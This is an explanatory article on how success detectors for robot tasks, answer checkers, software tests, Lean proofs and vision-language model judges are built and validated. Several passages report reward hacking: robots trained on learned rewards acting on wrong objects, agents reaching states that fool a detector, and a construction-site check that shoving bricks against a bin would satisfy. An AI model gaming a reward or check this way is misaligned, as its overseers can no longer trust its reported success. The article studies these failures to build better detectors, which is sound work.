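# Why success detection is easier in narrow domains than for general tasks

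## What is a success detector, and what makes its domain narrow?

A success detector is a program or model that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. It takes a description of the task and a record of the attempt, which can be a video of a robot arm, the final state of a simulation, a piece of software or a page of prose. Some detectors are little more than a few lines of code, such as the checkmate test in a chess program. Others are large neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples.

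The demand for success detectors comes mostly from machine learning, where systems make far more attempts than people can watch. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a comparison of detectors for robot tasks, notes that one experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, and that researchers increasingly have a model judge them and treat its answer as the truth. A common view is that a detector made for one narrow job will do this better than a detector meant for every job. That view combines three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

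### From a task and a record to a verdict

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write the general form as a function F(g, e), where g is the task specification and e is the evidence of what happened. A success detector is the case where the output is "success" or "failure", or a probability of success plus a cutoff. Many of the 114 methods they survey return something else, such as an estimate of the robot's progress or a choice between two attempts.

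In an example from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), the task description is one sentence telling the robot to put a colourful ring on the central wooden peg. The record of the attempt is ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera. The description and the record both go into a vision-language model. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, and a vision-language model also accepts images. RoboJev converts the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability, which was 0.995 for one successful attempt.

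A detector bases its verdict on a success criterion, the condition that an attempt must meet. Chen's criterion is that the robot has carried out the instruction by the end of the recording, so a dropped ring or a ring on the wrong peg counts as a failure. A detector can accept a failure, which is a false positive, or reject a success, which is a false negative. How serious each error is depends on how the verdict is used.

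### What people use the verdict for

One use of a success detector is to provide the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to do more of whatever earned a high one. A video game supplies a score that can serve as the reward, but a robot pushing a memory module into a computer board gets no score. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a success detector instead. An operator steered the robot through the task and clicked a button whenever it had succeeded. The images from those moments became examples of success, the other images became examples of failure, and a small neural network learned to tell them apart. *SERL* (2024), a software package for this kind of training, sets the reward to the logarithm of such a network's estimated probability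 of success, so a state scored at 0.9 earns about −0.1 and a state scored at 0.01 earns about −4.6.

Reinforcement learning favors anything that raises the reward, and a state that fools the detector gets the same reward as a real success. Raising the score without doing the task better is known as reward hacking. *CriticHack* (2026) demonstrates this with a robot. In all five training runs that used a learned reward, the robot succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Five further runs used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward. They raised success at least as much without changing the rate of wrong-object failures, which suggests that the learned reward caused the increase. False positives are the more harmful error here, so builders try to prevent them. For *PAKT* (2026), the training images for each task (roughly 1,500 successes and 3,000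 failures) deliberately included near misses, such as a part that was only partly inserted.

Detectors also filter training data. A robot can learn by copying recorded attempts if the recordings show the task done properly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) ran their detector over human demonstrations of gear handling and trained robot controllers only on the ones it accepted. The controllers then succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the task. When a detector used this way gives a false positive, the controller is trained to copy a failed attempt.

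A third use is measuring performance. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps inventing new tasks for a simulated robot and has to check which ones the robot has learned. For each task, a language model writes a short program that checks for success. If the task is to run forward, the program can test whether the robot's position has passed some threshold. If the check passes, the system archives the task as learned, and otherwise it sends the task back for revision. In a study with 50 participants, human judgments matched the detector's 72.7% of the time, so the count of learned tasks deserves some caution.

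Finally, a verdict can trigger a retry. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model compares camera images taken after each step of a robot's task with a description of the expected result, and the robot repeats the step if they don't match. If each step works 80% of the time, the probability that five steps in a row all work is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With a checker that is right 93% of the time and up to five retries per step, the calculated probability is 0.91.

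That number follows if the checker is equally reliable on successes and failures. On each try, the step works and the checker accepts it with probability 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.744. The step fails and the checker accepts it anyway with probability 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014. Otherwise the robot tries again. So when the robot moves on, the step has really worked about 98.2% of the time, and the probability that five such steps all worked is 0.91. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from false positives, because a false negative only leads to another try (at least when trying again does no damage).

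### Criterion, evidence and reading

Du and colleagues give two reasons why success detection is hard. It can be difficult to tell what state the world is in, such as how objects are arranged in an image, and it can be unclear which states count as success. Their example of an unclear goal is "generate an entertaining story".

A detector may misjudge the state of the world because the record doesn't contain the answer or because the detector misreads the record. Liang and colleagues separate these problems when they label robot videos, using one label for whether the condition holds and another for whether a given camera shows enough to judge. Success detection therefore requires a clear criterion, sufficient evidence and a correct reading of that evidence. Each needs a different remedy, since a better camera can capture details that a better model couldn't recover from the existing video,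 but it won't settle what a criterion such as "entertaining" means.

Du and colleagues worked with a robot arm that put gears on pegs in a basket or took them off. The criterion for putting a gear on is nearly obvious, since the gear should be on its peg, but someone still has to choose when it must be there. Their rule counts an attempt as a success if it begins in a failure state and ends in a success state. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which also concerns robot training, counts an attempt as a success if the condition holds at any moment. A gear that slides onto the peg and falls off again would fail under Du and colleagues' rule but pass under the *SOLE-R1* rule. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, and two people who applied the same one would seldom disagree.

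Getting enough evidence to judge success is harder than it looks. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a similar task, inserting a peg into a socket, and kept 500 attempts that the robot's own check had logged as successes. In 159 of them, the peg was not in place. A detector that used only the motion of the robot's joints caught 65% of these false successes on held-out attempts, while one that used a camera image of the final state caught 94%. Bedi ran only two simulated tasks, with a single random seed and perfectly clean joint readings, and regards the 65% as optimistic for a real robot. Camera images can also be inadequate. Over a third of the single camera views that Liang and colleagues labelled gave partial or insufficient evidence, and none of the 27 evaluators they tested could report this. People can't always judge the outcome either. Chen set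 aside 65 of 200 clips from public robot datasets because the outcome was ambiguous, though a vague instruction may have caused this as often as a poor camera angle.

A success detector must also interpret the record correctly. The visible difference between a seated peg and an unseated one can be a few dozen pixels, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. They found a model that called a bolt inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another of their cases, a robot was supposed to pick up some grapes. The grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model answered "success" even though it had all three views, so it had the evidence it needed and misinterpreted it.

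The story presents almost the opposite problem. Its whole text is visible, with no bad camera angle or hidden contact between parts, but the criterion is unclear because "entertaining" doesn't specify who must be entertained or how much. A ten-year-old and a literary editor may disagree about the same story and both be right, and a closer reading of the text won't settle their disagreement.

One could set a rule that a story succeeds if seven out of ten adult readers finish it and ask for another. The criterion is then clear, and reading the evidence is a matter of counting. But the evidence takes more work to collect, because someone has to find ten readers for every story. A detector that receives only the text has to predict how those readers would respond. Plenty of people would also object that the rule isn't quite what they meant by "entertaining", while hardly anyone would raise that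 objection about the gear.

### What stays fixed in a narrow domain

A domain is narrow when the tasks form a small family, the setting barely changes, the same sensors record every attempt, and similar agents make the attempts. These similarities are a better guide than the domain's subject, such as gears or socks. The gear experiments meet all four conditions. They used six tasks (inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear), one type of arm, one basket and one camera, and human operators at the controls provided the training data.

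Navasardyan and colleagues give a similar list of what stays constant within a typical robot dataset, and they add the procedure for assigning labels. In practice, that procedure is the success criterion, so a detector trained on one dataset needs to learn only one team's idea of failure.

A system like OMNI-EPIC is at the other end, since in principle it has to judge any task that someone can describe in words. Most cases lie in between. Du and colleagues also used a simulated house in which people improvised the tasks, so a request for a banana could be phrased in many ways. The house and the sensors stayed the same as the number of tasks grew.

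Under this definition, even a small change can take a detector outside its domain. If someone moves the camera to the back of the basket, the gear task stays the same, but the images no longer resemble the ones the detector learned from. A difference between a detector's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Du and colleagues tested several kinds: unfamiliar agents, unfamiliar tasks, a different camera, and extra objects in the basket.

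Agents are probably the easiest of these to overlook, because reinforcement learning changes the agent while the detector stays fixed. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how the robot learns to reach states unlike any in the detector's training data, some of which the detector wrongly labels as successes. Much reward hacking can therefore be seen as distribution shift caused by the detector's own reward, and a domain that starts out narrow may widen during training.

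Narrowness also doesn't guarantee a clear criterion. A greeting-card company that wants funny four-line birthday verses has a very narrow domain but still has to decide what is funny. Conversely, a clear criterion can apply to a broad domain, as "the program passes its tests" does to many kinds of programs.

### Three claims in one

The view that success detection works better in narrow domains could mean that success is easier to define there. If so, people should agree more often about which attempts succeeded in those domains. In the simulated house, disagreement between raters limited even human judges to a score of about 88%, where guessing scores 50%. Testing the idea would require comparing that figure for narrower and broader sets of tasks, and separating disagreement about what counts as success from misreading of the video.

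It could also mean that a detector is easier to validate, meaning that it takes less work to find out how often it is wrong. Validation is harder in a broader domain because the test attempts are divided among more settings, leaving fewer for each. Chen tested RoboJev on 268 attempts by one model of robot arm, which tells us a fair amount about how well it works on that arm in that laboratory. The test on unfamiliar robots and laboratories was larger, at 459 attempts, but it covered eight settings, the smallest of which contributed 16.

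The claim that success detection is easier in narrow domains could also mean that a specialised detector, written or trained for a single domain, is more accurate than a general one meant to judge many kinds of task. Only a direct comparison on the same attempts can show that, and the result depends on whether the attempts come from the specialised detector's own domain. A high score on a detector's own benchmark isn't enough, because the score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector.

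A success detector can be inaccurate even in a narrow domain such as sock folding. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes two detectors for this task. The first was a script that judged a sock by its shape and area, and its false positive and false negative rates were around 20%. For the second, the researchers labelled several hundred of the robot's attempts by hand and trained a classifier on the final images. The classifier was still wrong about 15% of the time, even though the domain was very narrow, people could tell which socks were folded, and a modest set of labels was enough to estimate the error rate.

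## How are success detectors built?

Most success detectors are built by writing down what success looks like, labelling examples, or using a large model that someone else has already trained. The sock-folding researchers built one detector by writing down what a folded sock looks like and the other by labelling examples. All three methods need a success criterion, but they differ in who supplies it and how much of that work someone has to repeat for the next task.

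### Testing the state of a simulator

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a detector for a simulated task can look up what happened. The builder writes a state predicate, a condition on the stored values that is either true or false. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use such predicates in RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks that test how well general-purpose AI models can operate robots.

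In one of these tasks, the robot has to put a white mug on a table. The checker tests the mug's position, its contact with the table and its release by the gripper. In simplified form:

success = (distance from mug to table centre < *d*) and (mug touches table) and (gripper has let go of mug)

The builder chooses the threshold *d*. If the robot lowers the mug onto the right spot on the table but keeps its fingers closed around it, the first two tests pass and the third fails. A detector that judged only a photograph of the final scene could easily accept this attempt, even though the mug would leave the table as soon as the arm moved up. If the robot instead stops with the mug three millimetres above the table, the contact test fails, although a camera looking down can't show the gap.

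One recorded attempt passed through a state much like the first of these. Claude Opus 5.5, the model controlling the arm, commanded the gripper to open at step 340. The checker registered success at step 341, after only one of the 15 steps the model had requested. Yang and colleagues say only that the release may have triggered the success, but the timing is consistent with everything except the release already being in place.

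For other tasks, a detector has to check what happened during the attempt as well as the final state. When GPT-6 Astra tried to keep an inverted pendulum on target, the final frame looked like a success because the tip was 2.45 cm away, well inside the 10 cm allowed at the end. But the tip had earlier strayed past a 20 cm limit, and the last stable stretch lasted 0.565 seconds instead of the required full second. In another RobotWorld task, a piano key has to come up before a second press counts as a new note. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark for robot arms, also tracks events and their order, using evaluators that the AI model can't inspect.

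Whoever writes a state predicate has to translate an ordinary instruction into simulator variables, and the instruction is often ambiguous. "Put three fruits on the plate" could mean exactly three or at least three. The writer also has to decide how long a condition must hold and how often to check it, since a brief violation between two checks goes unnoticed.

Researchers have to repeat this work for every new kind of task. Yang and colleagues took their tasks from 20 earlier projects and kept the existing success conditions where they were suitable. Some of the walking and flying tasks came from environments designed around a continuing reward, which doesn't necessarily show that the robot has completed an instruction, so Yang and colleagues had to write a condition for them, such as reaching a destination after being pushed around. The method is much harder to use outside a simulator,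 because there is no stored variable for whether a real mug is touching a table. Someone has to install a sensor or estimate the contact from images.

### Comparing answers and running programs

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check a response without a camera or simulator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. The usual answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer.

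If a response ends with "so the probability is 0.50" and the reference is 1/2, the checker extracts "0.50", normalises it to 1/2, and finds a match. Without normalisation, it would compare two different strings and reject a correct answer.

The builder therefore has to supply the right answer to each problem and a rule for which other answers are equivalent to it. That rule can depend on the subject. One checker in the survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. That tolerance would be harmless for most physical measurements, but if the problem asks how many ways there are to seat guests and the answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

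For software, the checker runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and examines the results. The builder has to guess which mistakes a programmer might make. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the only test lists are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 9), then a program that always returns the last number passes. Adding the list (5, 2) catches it. No finite set of tests covers every possible list, though, so a pass is evidence, but not proof, that the program works.

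Success detection gets closer to certainty in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes both a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. The kernel doesn't check that the formal theorem matches the intended problem. For example, a theorem that begins "for every natural number smaller than zero" is true whatever comes next, because there are no such numbers, so we learn nothing from a correct proof of it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found empty statements of this kind in existing benchmarks, as well as statements that nobody could prove. The builder therefore has to translate the problem faithfully, which takes some skill in both mathematics and Lean.

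In all three cases, most of the detector can be reused. The same comparison program can mark thousands of problems, and the same kernel checks every proof. Only the answer key, the tests or the formal statement is new each time. Answer checkers tend to reject correct answers in unexpected forms, while software tests tend to accept faulty programs. However, Gupta and Joshi warn that the direction of the errors depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its category. When language models wrote tests for software repairs, many of those tests rejected the correct repair.

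### Training a classifier on labelled attempts

People can often recognise success on sight even when they can't express it in terms a program can measure. The trained sock classifier relied on this ability. Du and colleagues put people's verdicts into a visual question answering (VQA) format called SuccessVQA. Each training example contains a short clip, a question about whether the task succeeded, and a "yes" or "no" answer.

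Raters watch a recording of a whole attempt. They mark whether it succeeded and, if it did, the first frame in which the task was complete. When raters disagree, the majority decides the outcome. The "point of success" is the median of the marked frames.

In a made-up recording of 633 frames, an agent has to place a cactus to the left of a sofa. Two raters mark success, one at frame 300 and the other at frame 360, and a third thinks the agent failed. The recording counts as a success by two votes to one, with the point of success at frame 330. Du and colleagues would cut it into pieces of 211 frames, or about seven seconds, and keep roughly one frame per second, which gives three clips of eight frames. They would then fill in a template to get the question "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The answer is "yes" if the clip ends after the point of success, so it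 is "no" for the first clip, which ends at frame 211, and "yes" for the other two, which end at frames 422 and 633.

One recording has now produced three training examples. None of them records the third rater's doubt, since the answers are the same as if everyone had agreed on frame 330. The clip length was also chosen for convenience, to match the clips on which Flamingo, the vision-language model that Du and colleagues used, was originally trained. If judging a task requires comparing two moments 20 seconds apart, no single clip contains both.

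For the gear tasks, labels can switch from success back to failure, because a robot can knock off a gear that it has just put on. Raters gave each of the 101,789 gear demonstrations a separate set of labels for each of the six tasks, about 611,000 sets in all. For the simulated house, Du and colleagues made 1.4 million clips from 546,887 recordings. They used these examples to adjust the parts of Flamingo that process images, and left its language layers unchanged. They used the same format in every domain but trained a separate version for each. An existing detector for the gears had a more traditional design, with six small image classifiers, one per task, that judged single frames.

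Labelling on that scale is expensive, so Du and colleagues also tried reusing annotations from Ego4D, a collection of videos from cameras that people wore while doing everyday tasks. Ego4D's annotators had described the actions and marked the moment when an object begins to change state. Du and colleagues treated this moment as the point of success and used earlier parts of the same clip as examples of failure. They used Flamingo to turn each description into a question, so that "The person is scooping the ice cream" became "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?"

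This removed most of the labelling but changed the criterion for success, because the annotators had marked where a change starts, which can be some time before the task is done. The "failures" in this data are people who haven't finished yet, so the classifier's training examples may not include anyone who tries to scoop the ice cream and drops it.

The builder of a trained classifier supplies a labelling rule and many labelled attempts, and nobody has to write the criterion into the detector. But the trained classifier is hard to inspect. Anyone who reads the mug predicate can see that it doesn't test whether the mug is upright, whereas finding a similar gap in a classifier requires showing it a mug lying on its side.

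### Asking a model for a verdict

A model judge avoids much of this labelling because it starts with a pretrained vision-language model. In the simplest version, the builder only writes a prompt. For OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues gave a model one snapshot per second of the robot's behaviour, along with the task description and the code of the simulated environment. The prompt asked for a description of the images, some reasoning, and then "Yes" or "No". The builder also has to decide what the judge should do in doubtful cases, and this prompt told it both to make an educated guess and to say that the robot had failed. After preliminary tests, Faldor and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time weren't accurate enough for the job.

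A written "yes" gives no indication of how close the decision was, whereas Chen's RoboJev gives a probability. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a higher score makes the token more likely. RoboJev takes the scores *z*₁ for "true" and *z*₀ for "false" and calculates

p(success) = exp((*z*₁ + *b*₁)/*T*) / [exp((*z*₀ + *b*₀)/*T*) + exp((*z*₁ + *b*₁)/*T*)]

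The constants *b*₁ and *b*₀ can correct a bias towards one answer. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the difference between the scores affects the probability. Chen set it to 0.9 after fitting it on attempts held out of training. If the corrected scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If the corrected score for "true" is 2 higher, the probability is about 0.90. For the successful ring placement that received 0.995, it must have been about 4.8 higher.

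Fitting these constants is called calibration. If it works, about 90% of the attempts that receive a probability of 0.9 are successes. But the fit depends on the attempts used for it, and Chen found that RoboJev's probabilities were much less reliable on unfamiliar robots. The formula also has no output for "can't tell". The two probabilities always add up to one, so a video in which the robot's arm hides the ring still gets a number, which may or may not be close to 0.5.

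The model makes this calculation in a single pass, without writing an explanation. Chen puts the time at 0.26 seconds per attempt and the computing cost at about $0.19 per thousand verdicts, excluding the cost of preparing the videos and running the service. Adding a new task requires writing one new sentence.

RoboJev also needed labelled data, as Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded attempts before releasing it. Other AI models labelled 10,216 of these. Chen started with clips on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently gave the same verdict, then discarded any that Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged differently. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but it means that RoboJev's criterion for success is partly taken from those models, including any mistakes they share. Chen also created artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction.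 He notes that a shortened video may still satisfy a short instruction, which would make the "failure" label wrong.

### Learning progress or a grade

RoboJev outputs the probability that the ring is on the peg, so a value of 0.5 means even odds of success, not that the ring is halfway there. Some other models for robot tasks estimate how far the robot got, and they need a different kind of training data.

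*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to grade the final state of a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 4 means that the robot missed a single minor requirement, and a 5 means that it met all of them. Lee and colleagues chose grades after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to predict success or failure, another to predict progress on a continuous scale and a third to predict progress in five steps, and used each model's output as the reward for a robot. Both progress models worked nearly as well as the simulator's own record of success, while the success model did much worse. The simulator's record was also a success-or-failure signal, so the problem seems to be learning such a signal from video, at least in those three tasks. Lee and colleagues preferred five steps to a continuous scale because people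 can apply them more consistently.

Lee and colleagues also had too few examples of failure, because public collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on those could do well by always answering 5. They therefore paired the same videos with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models proposed the new instructions, and a vision-language model removed examples whose grade didn't fit. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instruction.

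These manufactured failures reduced the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 1.45 grades to 0.85 across the whole test set. They made almost no difference on videos from RoboArena, which already contained natural failures. This suggests that a builder with plenty of real failures from the robot in question can do without manufactured ones, but that a detector meant for many robots needs failures from many settings.

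In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of training for a model of the same name. The first uses successful demonstrations and assumes that progress rises evenly with time, so the fourth frame of an eight-frame clip gets a progress value of 4/8, or 0.5. Nobody has to label the frames, but the assumption is crude. A robot that spends half of its time reaching for a mug gets credit for half of the task before touching the mug.

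The second kind trains the model to judge whether each frame shows success. The last frame of a demonstration counts as a success and every earlier frame as a failure, so success is in effect defined as the point where a competent demonstrator stopped. Operators sometimes leave the camera running after the task is done, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source to work out where the task usually ends.

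The third kind uses failed attempts. It is hard to assign a progress value to these, for example when a robot carries a mug to the table and then drops it on the floor. The model therefore receives two recordings and learns which one carries out the instruction better. If one is a demonstration and the other a known failure at the same task, no further labelling is needed. Other pairs contain a recording of the wrong task, or a demonstration that runs forwards for a while and then backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. Every recording in a pair has eight frames, because otherwise the model might learn to prefer the longer one.

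Of these outputs, only Robometer's success estimate detects success directly. To get a verdict from a progress value or a grade, someone has to choose a cutoff. On RoboReward's scale, the natural choice is to accept only a 5, because a 4 by definition misses a requirement. In training, though, people may prefer to keep the finer scale. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales the grades to a 0-to-1 range to match demonstrations that use 0 for failure and 1 for success. If the grades are evenly spaced, an attempt graded 4 earns 0.75, most of the full reward, even though it strictly failed.

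### Letting a model write each check

OMNI-EPIC invents its own tasks, so its builders can't label examples of them or prepare a detector for each one in advance. Faldor and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a "universal reward function", which can detect whether a robot has completed any task.

The argument shows that every task needs a detector, but each task can have its own, as in OMNI-EPIC. The language model writes each check, a function named get_success, as part of the code for one simulated environment. The function applies only to that environment, so it is about as narrow as a detector can be. For a task about dodging balls, it returns "true" if 16 seconds have passed and no ball has hit the robot. The language model has to be general, because it must define success for football, for crossing a bridge and for each new task.

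Success detectors for more complex tasks can count the wrong outcome as success. In one task, the robot must clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks, placing each in the correct bin, and returning to its starting position. The get_success function checks whether every piece has been marked as placed and whether the robot is within a metre of where it started. The rest of the code marks a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the piece later touches the right bin. A brick that the robot shoves against the outside of the bin therefore counts as placed, even if it then bounces away. The robot can only succeed this way, because the bins are solid boxes and the robot can drive, turn and jump but has no arm.

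Faldor and colleagues generated this task in a run without any robot training, so no robot ever exploited the gap. The lines of code that reward the robot for placing a brick also set the marks that get_success reads, so a robot that learned to collect the reward by shoving bricks would pass the success check as well. For this task, that weakens Faldor and colleagues' argument that a separate success function is less open to reward hacking because it has no effect on what the robot learns.

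When the code fails to run, OMNI-EPIC returns the error messages to the language model and allows up to five attempts to fix it. This doesn't catch problems like the one in the construction-site check, which is valid code but tests for something weaker than the description. The method also works only if a program can access the relevant facts. Faldor and colleagues give the example of arranging boxes to resemble an elephant, where the simulator stores every box's position but has no variable for resemblance. For tasks like that, they would prefer to use a vision-language model once such models are accurate enough.

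The table compares the methods. Its last column lists tendencies, and a badly built detector of any type can err in other ways.

| Type of detector | Inputs | What the builder must know or supply | Cost of a new task | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State predicate | Positions, contacts and events stored by a simulator | The meaning of the task in simulator variables, with thresholds | A new predicate | Accepts a failure because a condition is missing |
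| Answer comparison | A final answer and a reference | The correct answer and the forms equivalent to it | One reference answer | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Software tests | A program | Inputs that expose likely mistakes, with the right results | A set of tests | Accepts a program that fails on untested inputs |
| Proof check in Lean | A formal statement and a proof | A faithful translation of the problem | One formal statement | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
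| Trained classifier | Images or video, sometimes with a question | A labelling rule and many labelled attempts | New labels, and often new training | Misjudges attempts unlike its training data |
| Model judge | A task description and images | A clear description, plus labelled attempts for any fine-tuning and calibration | One sentence | Misreads a detail and gives a verdict anyway |
| Progress or grading model | A task description and video | Demonstrations, real or manufactured failures, and a cutoff | One sentence, perhaps a new cutoff | Gives high marks to an attempt that narrowly failed |
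| Model-written check | A task description and simulator state | A prompt and a simulator that the code can query | One or a few calls to a language model | Tests for something weaker than the description |

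## How can we tell whether a success detector is right?

To find out how often a particular detector is wrong, someone has to compare its verdicts with more trustworthy ones. Known tendencies, such as answer checkers rejecting correct answers or model judges misreading small details, aren't enough to determine its error rate. The usual procedure is to sample some attempts, ask people to label them, measure how much the labelers agree, keep the sample out of the detector's training data, and count false positives and false negatives separately.

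### Sampling and labelling attempts

The sample should resemble the attempts the detector will judge in use. For example, a laboratory can record its own robot for a week and draw attempts at random. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the agent keeps changing, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs, at the start and the end of training. They cite a checker that worked without reference answers. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for a weak language model and 83% for a stronger one.

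Researchers often build test sets that deliberately differ from the conditions in which a detector will be used. Navasardyan and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures from each of their sources, which provides enough examples of both but means that the sampling determines the success rate. They also inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label. This makes the labels more reliable, but a detector in use will still have to judge ambiguous attempts, as well as unclear clips like the 65 that Chen left out of his accuracy figures.

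Raters should work independently and without seeing the detector's verdict, since they might otherwise copy it. If some of the attempts come from a simulator, researchers can also check the labels against the simulator's record of the outcome. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), a collection of robot failures, two vision-language models judged the outcome of certain videos, and an expert settled their disagreements. On a random tenth of the simulated reference videos, the labels matched the simulator's own predicates 99.8% of the time. This supports the labeling procedure but doesn't establish the same accuracy on videos of real robots. The expert also never sees cases where both models make the same mistake.

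### The ceiling that disagreement puts on accuracy

A detector's measured accuracy is its rate of agreement with the labels. If some labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will score below 100%. The rater ceiling is the highest score a perfect detector could be expected to get.

Suppose each rater is right about 90% of attempts and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect detector scored against one of these raters gets 90%. A detector that is right 95% of the time gets only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, because it receives no credit when it is right and the rater is wrong.

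*TripScore* (2025), a paper on evaluating travel plans, does the same calculation in reverse, with three possible verdicts instead of two. Pairs of people agreed 71.7% of the time, which implies that each person was right about 83.9% of the time. A model agreed with the human labels 60.3% of the time, and correcting for the raters' mistakes raises this to 68.9%. The correction assumes that each question has a right answer and that raters miss it at random.

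Combining several raters raises the ceiling. In the 90% example, a majority vote of three raters is right 97.2% of the time. The effect is larger when individual ratings are very noisy, as in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe places looked in images. The highest expected correlation between any model's scores and the human scores was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten, and 0.870 with twenty.

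It is therefore misleading to compare two people's agreement with each other to a model's agreement with an average of many people. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), on the quality of scientific figures, two human scores were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while a model was within one point of the average human score 93.4% of the time. The average is a steadier target than any single rater, so the model's higher percentage doesn't mean that it judges figures better than people do. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two raters can underestimate how closely a model could match their average, and that the gap grows as the raters become noisier. A fairer test would also compare each person with the average of the others.

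Adding raters helps only with some kinds of disagreement. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes mistakes, which come from things like tiredness or vague instructions, from systematic differences in how people interpret a criterion. Majority voting cancels many of the mistakes. But if six of ten raters think a towel with one corner sticking out is folded, the majority label reflects only their criterion, and a different ten people might have voted the other way. Differences in interpretation are the main difficulty with judging stories. Raters can also agree and all be wrong, for example when a bad camera angle leads them to the same mistake.

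### Counting errors by type

Let *a* be the false positive rate, which is the share of failures that the detector accepts, and let *b* be the false negative rate, the share of successes that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)] / 2

Guessing scores 50% on balanced accuracy, however many of the attempts succeeded. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high for a program that always gives the more common answer. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of RoboFAC-7B, a robot failure detector with a published accuracy of 80.6%. Its test set contained 960 failures and 244 successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. When they ran the detector on 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures correctly but only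 2 of the successes. Its balanced accuracy was (100% + 6.7%) / 2, or about 53%.

Balanced accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. A detector with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.18 has a balanced accuracy of 90%, and so does one with the two rates swapped. The one with few false positives would usually be the better source of rewards. The other might be better for shortlisting attempts that a person will check anyway. A useful report gives both rates and the number of attempts used to measure each.

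### Why precision depends on the success rate

Someone who uses a detector to filter training data wants to know what share of the accepted attempts really succeeded. This is the detector's precision, and it depends on the agent as well as the detector.

The precision of a detector that is right on 90% of successes and 90% of failures depends on how often attempts succeed. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, the detector accepts 450 of the 500 successes and 50 of the 500 failures, so its precision is 450/500, or 90%. If only 5% succeed, it accepts 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Its precision is then 45/140, or about 32%, and about two thirds of the filtered data is failures.

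| Success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 97% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |

To restore 90% precision at a 5% success rate, the detector would have to accept no more than five of the 950 failures, a false positive rate of about 0.5%. Early in training, when an agent rarely succeeds, a detector that scores well on a balanced test set may therefore accept more failures than successes.

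The success rate also affects how well calibrated a detector's probabilities are. Chen measures calibration by sorting the probabilities into ten bins. For each bin, he takes the gap between the average probability and the share of attempts that succeeded, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more attempts. RoboJev's average gap was 0.032 on the familiar model of robot arm and 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its probabilities were often too low.

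A detector can become miscalibrated when the success rate changes, even if it distinguishes success from failure as well as before. If half of the attempts succeeded when its builder fitted the probabilities, an output of 0.9 means the evidence favours success by nine to one. If only 5% of attempts now succeed, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 0.32.

### Recovering the true success rate

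The overall success rate often matters more than the verdict on a single attempt. For example, researchers who want to know whether a new robot controller is better than the old one may count how many attempts the detector labels as successes, but that count includes the detector's errors.

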